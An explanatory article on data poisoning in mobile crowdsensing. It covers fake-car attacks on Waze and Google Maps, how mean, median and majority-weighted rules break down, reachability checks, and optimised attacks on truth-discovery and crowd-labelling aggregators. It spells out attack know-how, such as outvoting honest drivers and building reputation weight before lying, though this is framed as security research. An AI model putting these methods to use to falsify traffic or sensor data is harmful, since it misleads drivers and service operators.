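# Data poisoning in mobile and edge aggregation, and its detection by plausibility checks on mobility traces

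## How mobile reports become statistics and models

Data poisoning in mobile and edge aggregation is the submission of false location or sensor data to a service that combines data from many devices, so that the combined result is wrong. Such services, known to engineers as mobile crowdsensing, turn messages from phones, vehicles and small sensors into traffic speeds, crowd densities, pollution maps and trained models. *Credibility on Crowdsensing Data Acquisition* (da Silva Neto, Gomes and Soares, 2019) describes a typical system as a platform (usually in the cloud), the people who collect data for it with their own devices, and the customers who use the result. The method is cheap because members of the public carry the instruments, which also leaves the operator with little control over what the instruments send. One family of defences tests whether a device's reported movements could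 really have happened.

### From a phone to a published speed

Suppose a driver is using a navigation app. The phone works out its position from satellite signals and sends the operator a report, a short message that gives a place, a time and often a sensor reading, in this case the car's speed. The positions that one device reports, in time order, form its trace, or trajectory. Google's *The bright side of sitting in traffic* (2009) explained to the public that each phone sends anonymous data on how fast it is moving, and that Google combines this data with the speeds of other phones on the road.

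*Unsupervised Learning for Trustworthy IoT* (Banerjee, Giannetsos and colleagues, 2018) uses a fuller report format, with a block of measurements, a time interval, the device's location, a digital signature and a certificate the server can use to check the signature. A valid signature shows which key signed the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but it is not evidence that the car was travelling at 50 km/h or that there was a car.

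The aggregator is the server that combines many reports into one result. It may be in a data centre, or an edge server may do part of the work. An edge server is a computer close to the devices, for example at a mobile base station or a roadside unit. In a simple design for road speeds, the edge server matches each position to a stretch of road, gathers the reports for that stretch over perhaps two minutes, and uses a rule to combine them into one number. It sends the number, and perhaps the count of cars behind it, to the central service. This saves bandwidth and keeps raw positions local. It also makes false reports harder to find later, because the central service never receives the individual reports and the trace of a car that crosses the city is split across several edge servers.

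The speed a customer sees may not come from live reports alone. According to *Data foundation*, the documentation for one of Google's road-data products, Google combines aggregated live data from Maps users with historical traffic patterns, information from partners such as local transport departments, and incidents that users report. Where a road has few live signals, the system relies more on historical patterns. This should reduce the effect of a single false report on a quiet road, though how much depends on the weights. But the historical patterns come from the same aggregated user data, so a false speed that the aggregator accepts can also enter the record of normal speeds for that road and hour, though much diluted.

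Privacy rules also shape the data. In 2009 Google told users that it permanently deleted the start and end of every trip so that nobody could learn where an anonymous car came from or went. As a result, anyone who later inspects the shortened trace cannot tell whether the car set off from a kerb or suddenly appeared on the road.

### Rules for combining reports

The aggregator's simplest rule is to count the devices in an area, for instance to estimate crowd density. Each invented device raises the count by one. The mean is the sum of the reported values divided by the number of reports. The median is the middle value when the reports are sorted, or the mean of the two middle values if the number of reports is even.

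A reliability-weighted mean gives more reliable reporters more influence. In truth discovery, the aggregator estimates the true values and each reporter's reliability together. Under local differential privacy (LDP), each phone adds random noise to its data before sending them, so the aggregator needs many reports to produce a usable estimate of the total. Secure aggregation instead uses cryptography to reveal only the sum of the reports to the server. In federated learning, devices train a shared model on data that stay with them and send only parameter updates. The server computes the federated average of these updates, often giving more weight to devices that hold more data.

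Deployed services may combine reports using their own rules. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015), Wang, Wang and colleagues studied Google's navigation app Waze by sending groups of slow and fast virtual cars past the same spot at the same time on empty roads. They inferred that Waze calculates the speed on its map by counting each car in the larger group at that group's speed and each car in the smaller group at the average speed of all the cars, which gives the majority more influence than it would have in a plain average.

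### Poisoning, faults, spoofing and evasion

Data poisoning means submitting false data to make a statistic or a trained model come out wrong. This purpose distinguishes it from a fault. Besides deliberate falsification, da Silva Neto and colleagues list hardware and software failure, network problems and noise as sources of misleading data. A phone forgotten in a parked car and reporting 0 km/h from the edge of the road changes the average as much as an attacker's phone sending the same reading. However, many faults produce errors in different directions that partly cancel over a large sample, whereas an attacker chooses errors that add up.

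Satellite spoofing is harder to distinguish from data poisoning, partly because people commonly call both "GPS spoofing". One definition in *spoofing*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers the transmission of delayed or false satellite signals to manipulate the position that a receiver computes. The receiver then reports a false position, even though it works as designed and its owner means no harm. Making one's own phone report a false position is data poisoning, because the satellite signals are genuine and only the message is false.

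Interference with satellite navigation can make many phones report wrong positions at once, even though their owners are not attacking a traffic map. It can drown out the true signals or imitate them. Spider's Web's *GPS wariuje nad polskim morzem. "Nie ufajcie mapom w telefonach"* (2026) reported measurements by Poland's National Institute of Telecommunications around Gdańsk, which found significant interference lasting for hours on 70 per cent of days in May and June 2026. Phones lost the signal and showed wrong positions, and at one time a car-hire app placed its vehicles at sea or in the Russian region of Kaliningrad. The institute blames electronic warfare systems in the Baltic region, according to both that article and Galka Reczko's *Phones, drones and ships running blind as GPS malfunctions across Poland* (2026). An aggregator that permanently banned every device with an impossible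 position would exclude these phones as well as the attackers'.

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) places poisoning at the training stage, where the attacker inserts or modifies training samples, and evasion at the deployment stage, where the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it. NIST also distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model's parameters directly, most often by sending malicious updates in federated learning. One campaign can combine several of these attacks. For example, if an operator has trained a classifier to recognise false traces, an attacker can use evasion to shape a trace that the classifier accepts, and the speeds in that trace then poison the map.

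### The adversary

A claim that an aggregator is secure means little unless it specifies what the attacker wants, knows and controls. The attacker may want general damage or a chosen result. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studies transport models trained on crowdsourced vehicle traces, writes both goals as optimisation problems. Let $\bar{x}$ be the clean data, $x$ the poisoned data and $S(x)$ the model trained on $x$. An attacker who wants general damage maximises the distance $|S(x) - S(\bar{x})|$. An attacker with a target picks a desired model $y^*$, such as a classifier that mistakes trucks for bikes, and minimises $|S(x) - y^*|$. This attacker also keeps $\|x - \bar{x}\| \le \delta$, a limit on the total change to the data, so that the change stays inconspicuous. On a traffic map, general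 damage would mean wrong speeds all over town, while a targeted attack might make one street look jammed so that drivers take another. Users have less reason to complain about the targeted attack because the rest of the map stays correct.

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model and its settings, a black-box attacker can at most send queries and observe the answers, and a gray-box attacker is in between. Researchers assume full knowledge, as in the optimisation above, to test a system against the worst case, but few real attackers would have it. A black-box attacker can still learn a lot about how a traffic map works, because the map is public and anyone who can send reports can also watch their effect. The Waze experimenters reconstructed the averaging rule this way.

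The attacker's share of the reports matters most for simple statistics. Ramirez, Kim and colleagues (2021) note in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* that research on poisoned training sets typically limits the attacker to less than 30 per cent of the samples. That can be many samples in a large training set, but only a few cars on a street, because the share that counts is the share on one stretch of road in one time window. Two false cars among four honest ones make up 33 per cent of the cars there, even if they are a negligible share of a hundred thousand in the whole city.

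An attacker can raise that share more easily with Sybil devices than with real phones, which cost money. A Sybil device is software that the aggregator counts as a separate participant, and Wang and colleagues showed with Waze that one person could run large numbers of them. A defence that assumes an honest majority therefore implicitly assumes that something else keeps Sybil devices out.

Devices under one person's control can also act in concert. *RDPP-TD* (2025), a proposal for private truth discovery, lists collusion as a threat of its own: several participants submit similar values, and their agreement misleads the computation. Banerjee and colleagues add patience. In their model, colluding attacker $i$ starts from the true value $x_i^t$ and reports at step $\tau$

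$$x_i^{(a)}(\tau) = \min\left(x_i^t + \tau\delta + \eta_i(\tau),\; T\right),$$

where $\delta$ is now a small step, $\eta_i$ a little random noise and $T$ the value that the attackers want the system to accept. If traffic crawls at 20 km/h and the attackers want the map to show 50, a step of 1 km/h gets them there in thirty reports, noise aside, and none of the thirty stands far from the one before. Real conditions drift too, as temperature does between day and night, so an aggregator has to keep updating its notion of normal. Each update on data that already contain the attackers' reports moves that notion towards $T$.

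### How many false reports it takes

Four cars drive along a street at 50 km/h, and a fifth device falsely reports 0. The mean falls to 200/5 = 40 km/h, but the median of 0, 50, 50, 50 and 50 is still 50. More generally, if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the reports falsely give the value $f$ and the honest reports average $\mu$, the mean becomes $(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon f$, so it shifts in proportion to $\varepsilon$. The median stays at 50 at first and then drops abruptly, as the table shows for the same four honest cars and a growing number of false zeros.

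| False reports of 0 km/h | Share of all reports | Mean (km/h) | Median (km/h) | Waze's rule, as inferred (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40 | 50 | 48 |
| 2 | 33% | 33 | 50 | 44 |
| 3 | 43% | 29 | 50 | 41 |
| 4 | 50% | 25 | 25 | no majority |
| 5 | 56% | 22 | 0 | 10 |

Statisticians summarise this behaviour in the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of false reports that can move an aggregate arbitrarily far. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) restates Donoho and Huber's 1983 definition, which adds a set $Y$ of arbitrary values to a sample $X$ of good observations. The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of added values at which some choice of $Y$ can drive the estimate $T(X \cup Y)$ without limit away from $T(X)$. For $n$ good values this fraction is $1/(n+1)$ for the mean and 1/2 for the median, as *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression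 depth median* (2020) notes. With four honest cars, it therefore takes one false report out of five to move the mean arbitrarily far, and four out of eight to move the median that far.

Adding values describes an attack by Sybil devices, which report alongside the honest ones. An attacker who takes over existing phones replaces honest values instead, which changes the breakdown points slightly, to $1/n$ for the mean and $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor / n$ for the median. With five cars, one false report is enough to break the mean and three are enough to break the median. No equivariant estimator, meaning one whose result shifts with the data when all values shift together, can do much better than the median, since the best breakdown point for such estimators is 1/2 according to *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017). Once false reports outnumber honest ones and agree with each other,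 the values alone are not enough to tell which group is real.

For road speeds, the breakdown point slightly overstates the robustness of the median and rather understates that of the mean. Road speeds are bounded, and a server can discard a report of 5,000 km/h, so one car can shift the mean only by the amount that the formula above gives. False reports can shift the median even below the breakdown point if honest drivers' speeds differ. For example, five cars at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 km/h have a median of 50, and adding two false zeros, 29 per cent of the reports, lowers it to 40. As long as fewer than half the reports are false, the median stays within the range of the honest values, but that range reaches down to zero on a street where some honest drivers are parking or waiting at a light.

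### What movement adds

A plausibility check tests whether a report or trace could have come from a real device moving in the real world. It may examine one report, a whole trace, or how a trace fits those of nearby devices.

Ordinary outlier filtering compares a value with other values for the same quantity. It would catch the report of 5,000 km/h, and perhaps a lone 0 on a fast road. With mobile devices the aggregator has something more to go on, because successive positions constrain one another. Consider two reports from one phone, each on a real street and each with a speed of 30 km/h. Neither is odd in itself. If they lie 6 km apart and one minute separates them, the car would have had to travel at 360 km/h. This is the reachability constraint: the distance between consecutive positions must not exceed the highest possible speed multiplied by the time elapsed,

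$$d(p_1, p_2) \le v_{\max}\,(t_2 - t_1).$$

The reported speed must also match the positions. If a phone reports 0 km/h while its position changes by 250 metres in 30 seconds, the data are inconsistent, because that movement implies an average speed of 30 km/h.

Satellite interference can make honest phones break these rules too, so a violation proves that a position is wrong but not why. With a top speed of 130 km/h, a device needs more than four and a half minutes to travel between two streets 10 km apart, so an attacker cannot use it to make both look slow on the map within the same two-minute window. The attacker needs a second device with its own consistent trace. But a fake car that moves along a single real street at 5 km/h breaks neither rule.

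## False vehicles in crowdsourced traffic maps

In the mid-2010s, a single invented car of this kind could turn a road red on Waze if nobody else on it was using the app. Wang and colleagues, who inferred the Waze averaging rule in the table above, published the experiments in June 2016. They used software that imitated phones running the app and sent Waze whatever positions and speeds they chose. To avoid misleading real drivers, they picked remote roads, worked mostly between 3 and 5 in the morning, scanned the area throughout and stopped if a Waze user came near, which happened in two tests. Because of these precautions, the false cars were never tested against data from real drivers, and the team simulated honest traffic when a test needed it.

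### What the map counts as a jam

The team began with three Texas roads: a highway, a local road and a residential street, with speed limits of 65, 45 and 25 mph. Waze marked them as congested when its calculated speed fell below 40, 20 and 15 mph respectively. When no other users were nearby, one slow car always made Waze show a jam. The result was the same on 18 more roads in five other US states and British Columbia.

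Slow cars alone did not create a false jam in Haifa, where a team at the Technion, an Israeli university, attacked Waze on the university's campus. Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues report in *Exploiting Social Navigation* (October 2014) that they first placed groups of invented stationary cars along a campus road. No jam appeared, presumably because Waze treated them as drivers who had opened the app and not yet set off. Larger groups crawling at 15, 8 and then 2 km/h had no effect either. The team concluded that Waze was comparing the current speed on a road with earlier speeds there, so slow cars looked normal on a campus where everybody drives slowly. They then had 15 invented cars drive the route at 70 km/h for twenty minutes before slowing down. Waze showed a jam with an average speed of 8 km/h, which stayed on the map for about twenty minutes after the cars had stopped driving.

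The fast phase poisoned the record of normal speeds, and the slow phase then poisoned the live speed. A service that judges congestion relative to a road's own history avoids false alarms on slow streets, but it gives an attacker a second quantity to falsify. It is unclear how this use of a road's history fits with the fixed thresholds in Texas. Waze may have judged congestion by road type where it had little recent data, or it may have changed its method between the two sets of tests.

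The false cars in Haifa imitated real traffic poorly. When one reached the end of the route, the software immediately returned it to the start, a jump that violates the reachability constraint. The team also started the cars at different times and varied their movements, but the jam still appeared when they turned these variations off. So in 2014, Waze applied no plausibility check strict enough to stop fifteen cars that moved in unison and jumped back to the start of the road.

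### Outvoting real drivers

Most roads worth attacking have real users on them, whose phones report normal speeds. Waze settled such disagreements by its majority-weighted average. For $N_s$ slow cars and $N_f$ fast cars passing together, the formula that fitted the team's readings was

$$S = \frac{S_{\text{maj}}\,\max(N_s,N_f) + S_{\text{avg}}\,\min(N_s,N_f)}{N_s+N_f},$$

where $S_{\text{maj}}$ is the speed of the larger group and $S_{\text{avg}}$ the plain mean over all the cars.

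If a highway has three honest cars at 65 mph and two false ones at 10 mph, the plain mean is 43 mph and Waze's formula gives (65 × 3 + 43 × 2)/5 = 56.2 mph. With four false cars, the mean is 33.6 mph and the formula gives (10 × 4 + 33.6 × 3)/7 = 20.1 mph. The two additional false cars lower the plain mean by about 9 mph and Waze's figure by about 36 mph.

The reason is easier to see if $q$ stands for the smaller group's share of the cars and $S_{\text{min}}$ for its speed. Substituting $S_{\text{avg}} = (1-q)S_{\text{maj}} + qS_{\text{min}}$ into the formula gives

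$$S = (1-q^2)\,S_{\text{maj}} + q^2\,S_{\text{min}}.$$

A minority's weight is therefore the square of its share. Two false cars out of five have a weight of 16 per cent instead of 40, which makes the published speed more robust. But once false cars are the majority, the honest drivers' share is squared instead, so three honest cars out of seven have a weight of only 18 per cent. With many cars at these two speeds, the published speed falls from about 51 to about 24 mph as the false share passes one half.

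The highway turns red when its calculated speed falls below 40 mph. Under a plain mean, false cars at 10 mph would bring the speed below that threshold once they made up a little over 45 per cent of the traffic. Under Waze's rule, they need to make up more than half. The rule therefore raises the share of false cars needed only slightly, and an attacker who reaches that share creates a much more convincing jam.

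The two worked cases are not equally well supported. Waze displayed speeds only for roads it had marked as congested, so the team could see a result only when it was slow enough to count as congestion. They first kept both groups of cars below the congestion threshold, which let them test every mix from four fast cars per slow car to four slow cars per fast car. When they then raised the fast cars' speed above the threshold, they could check the formula only when slow cars were in the majority.

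| Road | Limit (mph) | Congestion threshold (mph) | Slow / fast cars, first run (mph) | Fast cars, second run (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 65 | 40 | 10 / 30 | 65 |
| Local | 45 | 20 | 5 / 15 | 30 |
| Residential | 25 | 15 | 5 / 10 | 20 |

The 20.1 mph figure, for four slow cars and three fast ones, is within the tested range. The 56.2 mph figure extrapolates the formula to a case where most cars travel at full highway speed, for which the map would have shown no number.

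An attacker also has to keep a false jam going. On an empty road, the jam faded after 25 to 30 minutes, and Waze removed it within two to five minutes once the calculated speed returned to normal. In a 50-minute test, Wang and colleagues sent three slow cars through a stretch of road every ten minutes, along with two fast cars that represented honest drivers. The jam stayed on the map throughout, so an attacker apparently needed only one more car than the honest drivers had, provided that the slow cars kept coming back. Anyone who compares the traces can easily spot such regular loops.

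### How many devices one person can supply

If six false cars can outvote five real ones, the security of the map depends on how hard it is to add false cars. Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 virtual vehicles in a line along a secluded Texas highway at 15 mph for an hour, sending them back to the start every 15 minutes. A traffic jam appeared on the map after five minutes and remained until the end. One ordinary server with a single internet address ran all the vehicles, using only 2 per cent of its processor capacity.

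One car would have turned that road red, since nobody else was on it, so the test provides little evidence of how a thousand false cars would affect the map in rush-hour traffic. It does show that Waze accepted a thousand vehicles from one internet address without visible objection. A queue of that length on a remote road in the middle of the night should have looked odd even without any analysis of the traces.

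Google had owned Waze since 2013. False reports of accidents or roadworks on Waze spread to Google Maps after about two minutes, without verification, but the false jams did not.

In February 2020, the Berlin artist Simon Weckert made public a weakness in Google Maps. He walked through the city pulling a handcart with 99 second-hand phones, all running Google Maps navigation at once, according to Android Central's *Artist creates fake traffic jams in Google Maps with 99 phones*. Green streets on the map turned red, and the service began to steer cars elsewhere, as Malwarebytes' *Google Maps* (2020) recounts. The route included the street outside Google's office. Tavori, Turkcan and colleagues (2026) add in *Digital Eyes on the Road* that the long red stretch appeared after roughly an hour. The evidence is the artist's split-screen video, with no measurement of the real traffic and no trials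 with fewer phones, so it does not show how many of the 99 were needed.

The handcart is hard to catch with plausibility checks because the phones were real and accurately reported their positions and walking pace. The aggregator wrongly assumed that a phone in navigation mode on a street meant a car. Checking whether each device was really present would have passed all 99 phones. Checking for many devices moving together might have caught them, but it could also flag the phones on a full bus.

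An attacker with a cart of phones can affect only one street at a time. Cihan Eryonucu and Panos Papadimitratos, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, removed that limit in their 2022 study *Sybil-Based Attacks on Google Maps*. They used software to coordinate Sybil devices, which could appear at any place the attacker chose and report movement along any road at any speed. The Haifa and Texas experiments had already shown this kind of attack on Waze. Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos (2025), in *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation*, count the Google Maps attack among the successful attacks on commercial services that distorted traffic estimates for a chosen area without any device being there.

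### What a false jam costs drivers

A false traffic jam does harm mainly by changing the routes that the service recommends. Waze diverted drivers from a congested road only when it estimated that another route would be faster. On the Haifa campus, the false jam caused Waze to replace a recommended route of 1.5 km and three minutes with one of 1.6 km and four minutes. The loss is trivial for one driver, but researchers cannot ethically measure it for a whole town because they would have to experiment on the public.

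Söderhäll and colleagues therefore built a navigation service inside a traffic simulator. Their model of Ingolstadt, in Germany, has 187,500 vehicles over 24 hours, and half of them use the service. Each user reports a position and a speed every second. For each road, the server takes the mean of the speeds reported in the same second, then averages these means over a five-minute window that it updates every 30 seconds. It uses the result to compute the fastest routes. The service has no defence against false reports.

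The first set of attacks targeted a single driver. On three roads without other users, one invented car was enough to divert the driver. The speed it had to report ranged from 1 to 6 metres per second, depending on how slow the road had to look before the second-best route seemed faster. On three combinations of roads that real users were travelling in the morning rush hour, the attack needed 4, 6 and 12 invented cars, and in the last two cases the cars had to report a speed of 0.5 metres per second. Honest reports make the attack harder, as with Waze, and so does congestion elsewhere, because it slows the alternative routes too.

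If a server averages the reported speeds each second and then averages those values over a five-minute window, a slow false car gets more weight than an honest one. Suppose two honest cars a minute use a 200-metre street at 50 km/h, each spending about 14 seconds on it. A false car moving at 0.5 metres per second is on the street for the whole window, and for about half of that time it is the only car reporting. The server then computes a speed of about 13 km/h, although ten of the eleven cars were doing 50 km/h. Counting each car once would give an average of 46 km/h.

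For attacks on the whole population, the team looked for roads that many trips depend on. They used betweenness centrality, a measure that adds up, over all pairs of places $s$ and $t$, the share of shortest routes between them that pass through a point $v$:

$$c_B(v) = \sum_{s,t} \frac{\sigma(s,t\,|\,v)}{\sigma(s,t)}.$$

The attacks did not target highways that drivers entering the city could not avoid, because a false jam diverts only drivers who have an alternative. Combining six sets of target roads, three durations (20, 40 and 60 minutes) and three times of day gave 54 attacks, all using invented cars moving at 0.5 metres per second. The smallest attack used 14 invented cars in total and the largest used 825, but no attack had more than 151 active at once.

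During an attack, invented cars made up on average only about 3 per cent of the service's users but 76 per cent of the users on the target roads. The attacks succeeded because of this three-to-one majority. The rule inferred for Waze would have given the attacker more influence than a plain mean, because it would have cut the honest users' weight from 24 per cent to about 6 per cent.

Travel time rose by 20 per cent on average for drivers who avoided the target roads because of the attack, counting only the part of the journey where their route changed. If that part normally takes ten minutes of a half-hour trip, the driver arrives two minutes late, a delay of about 7 per cent over the whole trip. Drivers who used the target roads anyway showed no clear change in travel time.

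The effects also varied considerably around these averages. Morning attacks diverted most of the affected drivers but generally delayed them less than afternoon and evening attacks did, and in a few morning attacks the diverted drivers lost less time to slow traffic than before. The damage varied more when the false jams were clustered along one route with easy detours nearby than when they covered several alternative routes at once. The service could not predict the queues its own diversions would create. In one 60-minute evening attack, a single road received 110 more of the affected users than it would have otherwise.

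Diverting traffic also helps the attacker, because each real driver who leaves the target road takes away a phone that was reporting its true speed. The attacker can then withdraw some of the invented cars and still keep the road marked red. In the 50-minute Waze test, the fast cars returned every ten minutes whatever the map showed. Real drivers who follow the app's advice would probably do less to counter the false reports.

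### How the services have responded

Wang and colleagues told Google about their findings and kept testing the app as it changed. *Ghost Riders* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the study, reports that by October 2015 Waze sent a phone's position only while its user was driving and hid where trips began and ended. (Their 2016 paper dates this change to April 2016.) After press coverage in April 2016, Waze made the app's messages harder to read, but the team decoded them within a day. Waze then began to work with the researchers and required users to confirm a phone number by text message before they could see identifying details of others nearby, a check the team also got past.

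Most of these changes addressed another finding from the same study, that fake cars could follow real users. They made Waze users considerably harder to track, but none of them checks whether a car reporting 15 mph exists. To check that, the researchers proposed using records of physical encounters between phones, which an attacker using only software cannot easily fake.

According to Tavori and colleagues, Google publicly replied to Weckert in 2020 that it refreshes the traffic display from aggregated anonymous data. At that time it did not explicitly filter out an arrangement like the handcart. In 2025 Söderhäll and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no commercial navigation service had yet introduced a way to prevent or detect Sybil devices. This is weak evidence about Google's internal practices, because a company with such a filter would have good reason not to disclose it. The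 Haifa, Texas and Berlin results also apply to the services as they were in 2014, 2016 and 2020, and a repeat today might fail.

In June 2026 Tavori and colleagues still treated false congestion as an open problem. They argue that a determined attacker can often get round any defence that relies only on device reports, and they propose comparing the traffic map with street cameras. Researchers and an artist carried out the public demonstrations that the paper describes. Criminals have so far had a more obvious use for false positions in ride-hailing. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) mention large-scale scams there, including "ghost drivers" whom the app assigns to passengers, and *Ghost Riders* cites press reports from 2016 of Uber drivers in China who invented rides to collect bonuses. An invented ride earns money directly, whereas a false traffic jam is useful only to someone who gains from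 an emptier road or from a competitor's lost customers.

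## Aggregation that weighs reporters by reliability

Waze appears to favour whichever group of cars is larger, regardless of what those cars have reported before. An aggregator that compares each device's reports with everyone else's across many places can instead give more weight to reliable devices. Truth discovery does this by estimating reliability and the truth together. It rates a reporter as reliable if its reports are close to the estimated truth, and it estimates the truth with an average that gives reliable reporters more weight. The algorithm starts with a rough guess, then updates the reliability ratings and the estimated truth in turn.

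### How the weights arise

A widely used method is CRH, short for "conflict resolution on heterogeneous data". The server first gives every reporter the same weight. It estimates the value of each item, for example the noise level on one street, as a weighted mean. Then it measures how far each reporter was from those estimates over all the items it covered, sets new weights, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. In the form that Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, use for continuous values, the two updates are

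$$x_i^* = \frac{\sum_u w_u\, x_i^u}{\sum_u w_u}, \qquad w_u = \log \frac{\sum_k \sum_i (x_i^k - x_i^*)^2}{\sum_i (x_i^u - x_i^*)^2},$$

where $x_i^u$ is reporter $u$'s value for item $i$, $x_i^*$ the current estimate and $w_u$ the reporter's weight. Each sum covers only the reports that exist. The fraction compares the squared error of all reporters together with that of reporter $u$ alone, so a small error means a large weight.

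Suppose four phones measure noise on nine streets. On every street, the three honest phones read 60, 62 and 64 decibels, with the readings rotating among them from street to street so that all three are equally accurate overall. The fourth phone falsely reports 90 decibels everywhere.

| Round | Estimate for each street (dB) | New weight, honest phone | New weight, false phone |
|---|---|---|---|
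| 1 | 69.0 | 2.4 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 63.1 | 5.2 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 62.0 | 5.7 | 0.010 |

The first estimate is the plain mean, which the false phone has raised by 7 decibels. After three rounds, the false phone's weight is less than a five-hundredth of an honest phone's, and the error has almost disappeared. The method works best with several items. With only one street, the same updates still give the false phone very little weight, but they give almost 60 per cent of the weight to the phone that reads 62, only because its reading is closest to the estimate.

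### Buying weight with accurate reports

A subtler attacker reports 62 decibels on most streets and a false level on one, but with nine streets this still fails. If the fourth phone reports 62 on eight streets and 90 on the ninth, the estimate for the ninth settles at about 62.3. Errors are squared, so one error of 28 decibels counts as much against the phone as an honest phone's ordinary errors on almost 300 streets.

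When the same phone reports accurately on 200 streets and falsely on one, it receives a larger weight than any honest phone, and the estimate for the falsely reported street rises to 71 decibels, which is 2 decibels worse than the plain mean. The phone gets the larger weight because its reports on the other 200 streets are more accurate than an honest sensor's.

A fake device can copy the values already shown on a public map without measuring anything, and CRH will treat it as an excellent sensor. Agreement with the majority is therefore a poor sign of honesty in mobile systems, where the aggregator publishes the majority's values every few minutes.

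The items could also be 201 days on one street. The weight is then a reputation, and an account can build it up by reporting honestly for months, then lie on the day that matters. An operator can make old reports count for less, but then an account that has lied also recovers sooner. If new accounts start with an average weight, the attacker can abandon a device with a low weight and invent another.

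As with a plain mean, false reports shift the weighted result more where honest reports are few, so an attacker with a high weight has the most influence on quiet streets.

### Choosing the lies by optimisation

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems*, turned this trade-off into a calculation. Their items are multiple-choice questions, and the attacker wants to change as many of the final answers as possible:

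$$\max_{\tilde X} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left(\hat x_m \neq x_m\right),$$

where $\tilde X$ is the set of false answers, $x_m$ the result for question $m$ without them and $\hat x_m$ the result with them. The constraint is that $\hat x_m$ must be what CRH produces from the honest and false answers together. One optimisation therefore sits inside another, since every change to the false answers changes all the weights. The team replaced the count of changed answers with a smooth approximation and then alternated between running CRH and nudging the false answers in the direction that helped.

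Under this solution, fake users attack only the questions whose answers they have a chance of changing. If honest users favour one answer by 100 votes to 2, a fake user gains nothing by dissenting, so it votes with the majority. This raises its reliability weight, which it then uses to influence a closer question.

In the experiment, 30 smartphone users answered trivia questions in an app, choosing from 19 questions with four options each. Every fake user answered ten questions. To change 20 per cent of the results, just under 12 per cent of all users had to be fake in the optimised attack, compared with about 21 per cent when the fake users always chose the runner-up answer. These shares equal roughly four and eight accounts. The optimised accounts received high weights compared with the honest users, while the accounts that always chose the runner-up received very low weights.

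This test strongly favored the attacker, which knew the algorithm and every honest answer and submitted its own answers last. Miao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn these answers by eavesdropping on the users' connections, but encryption would make that difficult. On a live map, honest reports also keep arriving after the false ones.

For continuous values such as speed or temperature, Fang and colleagues let the attacker pick a set $T$ of target items and maximise the average squared shift,

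$$\max \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \left(\hat x_t - x_t\right)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_t^{\min} \le x_t^{\tilde u} \le x_t^{\max}.$$

Here $x_t^{\tilde u}$ is the value that fake reporter $\tilde u$ gives for item $t$. The limits are the lowest and highest honest values for that item, so an outlier filter does not flag the fake value. The report of 90 decibels in the example above would break this rule. An attacker who follows the rule can change the result only slightly on a street where the honest phones report similar values.

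The best-documented result comes from a dataset in which 38 people rated the emotion in 700 texts on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. When 10 per cent of the raters were fake, the average squared error on 60 target texts reached 93.69, a typical shift of 9.7 points. That is about 5 per cent of the scale, enough to matter for a borderline text but otherwise small. Fake raters who chose random values, or always the highest honest value, did less damage.

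Fang and colleagues also tested an attacker who sees only some of the honest values for the target items and repeatedly resamples them to estimate what the result would be without the attack. The attack weakened as the attacker saw a smaller share of these values, but it did better than the simple strategies in most cases. The attacker still had to know the aggregation method.

### Yes-or-no reports

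Many mobile reports are categorical, such as whether a road is blocked or clear. The usual reliability model for such labels, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, gives each reporter $k$ a probability $\alpha_k$ of saying yes when the truth is yes and a probability $\beta_k$ of saying no when the truth is no. The algorithm alternates between estimating the probability that each item is a yes and using those probabilities to re-estimate every reporter's $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$.

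A yes from reporter $k$ multiplies the odds of yes by $\alpha_k/(1-\beta_k)$. If both numbers are 0.9, the odds rise ninefold. If both are 0.5, the report leaves the odds unchanged. A reporter who is wrong nine times out of ten has values of 0.1, so its yes divides the odds by nine and counts as good evidence for no. An attacker who lies constantly therefore helps the aggregator once the model has estimated these values.

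In *Attack under Disguise* (2018), Miao, Li and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise the number of flipped labels plus a bonus for the fake reporters' own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The attacker again knows the method and all the honest labels. The team tested this attack on three sets of labels from paid online workers.

The attack was most effective on a task of judging whether smiles in photographs were genuine, which had 2,134 pictures and about eight honest labels for each. When 27 per cent of the workers were fake, it flipped nearly half of the results. Two fake workers, giving 250 labels each, flipped more than 10 per cent when added to 64 honest workers. On a task about the sentiment of tweets, with 20 honest labels per item, the attack flipped at most 2 per cent of the results with up to 27 per cent fake workers. The number of honest labels probably explains only part of the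 difference, because people also disagree more about smiles than about many other things. A third task, matching product descriptions, was harder to attack than the smile task despite having only three labels per item.

The number of fake workers can also fail to show how much of the data they supply. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who does not know the aggregation rule but can choose which items to label. The attacker picks items on which honest workers disagree and designs the labels against a substitute rule, hoping the attack will also work on the real one.

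On the product task, attacks built on two probabilistic stand-in models turned an average of 55 per cent of the correct results wrong across eight aggregation rules. Only 2.76 per cent of the workers were fake, but these five workers each labelled half of the 8,315 items and so supplied about 45 per cent of all the labels. On the tweets, five fake workers supplied about 11 per cent of the labels, and the average success rate was also 11 per cent. Limiting how many items one account can label would weaken this attack considerably, at least until the attacker opened more accounts.

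Attackers also did much worse when they could see less of the honest data. When the fake workers knew the honest labels for only 30 per cent of the items, their success rate stayed below 2 per cent on all four datasets. This was still far higher than the rate for simpler attacks, but it suggests that the alarming figures depend heavily on how much honest data the experiments let attackers see.

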